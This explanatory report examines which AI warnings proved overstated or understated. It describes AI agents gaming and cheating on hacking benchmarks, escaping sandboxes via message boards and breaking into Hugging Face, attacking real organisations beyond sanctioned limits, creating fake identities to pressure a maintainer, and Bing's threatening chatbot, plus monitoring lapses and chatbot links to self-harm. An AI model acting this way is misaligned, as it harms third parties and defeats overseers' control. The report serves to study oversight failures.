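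These results apply only partly to AI. Tornado warnings come from one agency, and people learn within an hour whether a warning was right, whereas AI warnings come from rival companies, resigning employees and outside critics, and may stay unsettled for years. Listeners who treat "the AI people" as one source will hold a company's false alarm against everyone else. Officials also have more reason than households to remember a mistake, because restricting a model may cost a company weeks of sales, while a household loses little by sheltering for half an hour.

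The alarm over GPT-2 did not stop officials from listening to a later warning. The bank chiefs met on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, even though commentators were still bringing up the slogan from 2019. This is a single case, seven years later and involving a different company, and officials were already worried about bank payments. It suggests that one famous false alarm doesn't make governments ignore later warnings, but we can't infer from it how they would react after ten false alarms in a year.

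The finding about probabilities is probably the most useful one for AI. "This model is too dangerous to release" sounds like a false alarm as soon as somebody releases a similar model and nothing happens. Someone who said "There is a one in ten chance that criminals will use this model for large-scale fraud within a year" would keep their reputation if the year passed without such fraud. If they made many such forecasts, listeners could check how often the harm came.

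### The scores

| Alarm | Claim and deadline | What happened | Could precautions explain it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People might use it for fake news, abuse and spam; no deadline | Little visible misuse | Hardly, since a similar model was public within six months | Mildly overstated; the slogan badly so |
| Q*, 2023 | A discovery could threaten humanity; no known deadline | It led to o1, which OpenAI released without disaster | Unlikely | Popular version overstated; letter unsettled |
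| Election fakes, 2023–24 | Fakes would flood or even swing the 2024 elections | Few viral fakes and no measurable effect on results | Only in part | Overstated |
| Biological weapons, 2023 | Without safeguards, a substantial risk that AI would enable many more attackers by 2025–26 | No known attack; a small trial found no clear benefit to novices | Possibly | Unsettled |

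## Which dangers from AI were understated?

The record includes misses as well as false alarms. Sometimes nobody warned of the danger. Sometimes somebody did, but the people who could have acted discounted the warning. Sometimes they took it seriously, but the harm came sooner than they expected or in a different form.

Somebody has predicted almost every kind of trouble with AI in general terms, but hardly anyone has done so in detail. It is therefore rarely clear that nobody warned of a danger, because that depends on how specific a warning has to be.

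### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own models, which it was testing at the time.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent was a separate copy of a model with its own task, and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with one another or the internet. Some began leaving messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, and some used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about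 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They gained access to some of its private data and code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack grew out of the agents' cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed that a second check would disqualify these answers, so they searched Hugging Face for clues to how the check worked. OpenAI wasn't using that check, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier without the break-in.

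OpenAI's testers assumed that the sandbox would hold, so they relaxed other precautions. They switched off the filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. They also did not monitor the models' written reasoning, although OpenAI already did this for much of its training and most of its internal coding agents. When the sandbox failed, little else was in place to alert OpenAI. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until 19 July.

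METR had warned of the danger on 19 May, two months before the disclosure, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR judged that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and expected such groups to become much harder to stop in the following months. It was right that trouble was close, but the trouble took a different form. OpenAI had launched the Hugging Face agents itself, and they were trying to get high test scores.

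Staff inside OpenAI had seen specific warning signs. Two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On-call staff traced similar activity in June and let the test continue. Yet the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know the message board existed or why it mattered, according to OpenAI's technical report. They accidentally cleared the board when they rebuilt the service, and the agents made another.

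Acting on these signs would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI has since used the incident to improve those monitors, so the version available in July might have alerted the team later.

Xbow, a firm whose AI agents test clients' security, revealed only after the breach that it had forgotten to switch on its safeguards in a laboratory test seven months earlier. Its agent broke into a system and stole credentials, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. Other testers could have learned from the incident if Xbow had disclosed it sooner.

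After the breach, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It is also changing its training so models earn credit for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

Two members of Congress, one from each party, cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their strongest models if the government ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the breach. The breach therefore gave the bill an example and perhaps some momentum, but didn't prompt it. The bill would also require developers to report incidents, but not those that happen during structured testing, so OpenAI would not have had to report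 this one.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. By the time of publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

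On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had some reason to treat whatever they found as simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real. By 9 September Anthropic had dropped its description of the incidents as closer to an operational failure, and it had good reason to be less reassured by the model's stopping. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single pieces of the original evidence without the rest of the run.

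Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. In replays of its run, the newest model usually kept attacking too, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's July account had therefore understated the problem, though the company published the correction itself within six weeks.

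The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the last week of July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Semafor noted that the companies' earlier incidents had involved no obvious attempt to con people.

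Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with one of the 35 with Sol. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The figures therefore can't establish that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely as Sol to misbehave.

### Were the tests to blame?

All these models were taking hacking tests with their safeguards reduced, and in several cases the test was set up wrongly. A sceptic can say the agents did roughly what their testers asked. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that the Hugging Face breach taught old security lessons, such as isolating whatever runs code, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

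The companies' own tests support part of this objection. OpenAI's models were in some cases at least 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents. The breaches are therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary customer's chatbot will do.

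They are much better evidence of what can happen inside a laboratory, where developers routinely test models with safeguards off. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as arguing that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". A hundredfold reduction in misbehaving agents may also still leave a few. It would cut 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent started the main message board.

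Faulty set-ups explain some incidents better than others. Anthropic's models reached the internet through an open connection, while OpenAI's had to break through a barrier. UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute concluded that the fault "does not fully explain" the behaviour. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

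METR's investigation found that OpenAI had clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw, and that agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused. METR agreed with the sceptics that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating.

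METR's findings have limits too. It had agreed with OpenAI to leave out how well the safeguards had worked and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It also did much of its reading with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. A second investigation should help. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine its four incidents, and in October it gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

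### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the test problems. That August a group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of the best score in each of the next four years. The forecasters' central estimate was about 13% for June 2022 and about 50% for 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

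In the same contest, the forecasters slightly overestimated progress on resistance to attack. They expected image-recognition systems to reach about 70% on a test of resistance to deliberate tampering, and the best result was about 67%. Ability, meanwhile, had exceeded their forecasts. That combination is more worrying than the reverse, though this was one small contest.

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made a similar error. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with a central estimate of 2035. Specialists gave it about 9%, with a central estimate of 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. Superforecasters had also given only about a 9% chance to the actual 2025 score on the MATH benchmark, and specialists about 21%. The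 specialists did better on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions. Both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Underestimates of this kind can themselves be dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that safety measures keep falling behind because abilities often arrive sooner than experts expect. UK AISI, for example, was late to reconsider internet access.

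But an ability that arrives early doesn't by itself prove a forecast of harm right. Suppose that in 2022 somebody gave AI a 10% chance of reaching some level by 2025, and thought that reaching it would bring a 20% chance of serious harm. The combined chance was 2%. Once AI reaches that level, the estimate should rise to 20% if nothing else has changed. That increase should worry anyone who had felt safe only because the ability seemed far off, but it still leaves an 80% chance that the harm won't happen.

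The remaining 20% depends on things like who can use the model, what they want and how good the defences are. A gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about any of these. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

### Bing's early signs

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Within days, users published conversations in which it insulted them, made threats and insisted on obvious falsehoods. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that long chats could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited each conversation to five questions.

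The chatbot had behaved this way before its launch. In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a trial version, called Sydney, was rude and belittling, and quoted some of its replies. The post drew wide attention only after the launch. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had warned Microsoft not to launch the chatbot without further training because it might give inaccurate or strange answers.

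In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested the new Bing in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Microsoft at first disputed this, then confirmed it.

Bing's chatbot is a clear case of a discounted warning, since Microsoft had both examples of the problem and advice from the model's developer. The damage was slight, because the chatbot upset and alarmed people but is not known to have seriously injured anyone, and a simple limit on conversation length stopped most of the trouble. Whoever decided to launch it misjudged its behavior more than the harm it would do.

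### Delusion and self-harm

Other chatbots have been linked to much more serious harm. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that a conversation that feels human, even though the user knows it is with a machine, could feed delusions. He had no confirmed cases. By 2025 users, relatives and journalists were describing many cases, and Østergaard called for systematic research.

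Reports of suicide came even earlier. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the death of a man who had spent weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot on an app called Chai. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his death, which the company denied ChatGPT had caused.

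These cases show that some people in crisis received dangerous replies, but not how often a chatbot makes a crisis worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But about 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service of that size will reach many people who are already at risk. The chatbot may even have helped some of them. Measuring its effect would require comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

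Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

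### Did fear of catastrophe crowd out these harms?

One explanation for the slow response is that people worried about AI were focused on larger risks. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of humanity, and place harm to individual users at the bottom of their scale of severity. They also give the main reason for considering the most severe risks first, which is that nobody can learn from a mistake that ends in extinction.

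Some evidence for this explanation comes from the companies' own practices. The tests that could have blocked OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update mostly covered malicious use. In April 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities its safety framework tracks, though it was the listed ability closest to what later worried psychiatrists. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

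The evidence is weaker outside them. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about immediate harms. Chai and Character.AI were not known for warnings about extinction, yet some of the earliest reported deaths involved their products. By one measure, immediate harms have also had the stronger response. Nine states have taken OpenAI to court over them, while the September warnings of catastrophe led to a voluntary accord. Courts can do little about an injury until it has happened.

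Commercial pressure and the rarity of the harm explain at least as much. A chatbot that agrees with its users is pleasant to use, so companies had a reason to welcome the behaviour that made it dangerous. Rare harm is also hard to find in advance. Suppose a chatbot seriously worsens the condition of one user in 100,000. A trial with 1,000 people would have a 99% chance of including no such case, but among 800 million users there would be 8,000, scattered across many countries and having private conversations.

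### Ignored and heeded warnings compared

In these cases, the warnings that companies and officials acted on were not consistently supported by stronger evidence than the ones they passed over, which suggests that they weren't responding mainly to the quality of the evidence.

| Warning | Evidence behind it | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial version of Bing, 2022 | Copies of its replies | A support forum | Launch as planned |
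| Chatbots and delusions, 2023 | An argument without confirmed cases | Readers of a psychiatric journal | Little visible change |
| Lack of monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | Employees' knowledge of their own workplace | Top executives | Tests still unmonitored in July |
| Message board at OpenAI, May 2026 | Direct observation | An internal team | No escalation to the leaders who needed to know |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's tests and a few public examples | Cabinet-level officials | Meeting with banks the same day |
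| Jailbreak of Fable 5, June 2026 | A demonstration that other models could reproduce | Cabinet-level officials | Both models offline within about a day |
| Astra's hacking ability, August 2026 | Several days of tests and expert opinion | OpenAI's leadership | Pauses and a restricted release |

The sighting of the message board was at least as strong evidence as the report on Fable 5, because the behaviour had already happened on OpenAI's own systems. The complaint about Bing included examples that Microsoft could have checked quickly. Østergaard's warning had the weakest evidence, and he presented it as a question that needed research.

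Most of the heeded warnings reached somebody who had the power to act and already took the source seriously. The e-mails about monitoring went unheeded even though they were sent to OpenAI's top executives. But nothing like the Hugging Face breach had happened yet when the two employees wrote, while the officials in April and June were hearing from large companies about a danger they already feared. The Astra finding came three weeks after the breach became public, under a framework that set out what OpenAI should do when it was unsure.

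The cost of responding doesn't explain the difference either. The monitoring that OpenAI later adopted cost little compared with two weeks of paused training. Withdrawing Fable 5 from every customer cost far more, but the government ordered it on less evidence.

Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a fair sample. The ignored warnings are on the list because trouble followed, and nobody has counted the complaints that Microsoft and OpenAI were right to set aside. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's executives received 200 worried e-mails in those months, the two about monitoring would have been much harder to pick out then than they are now.
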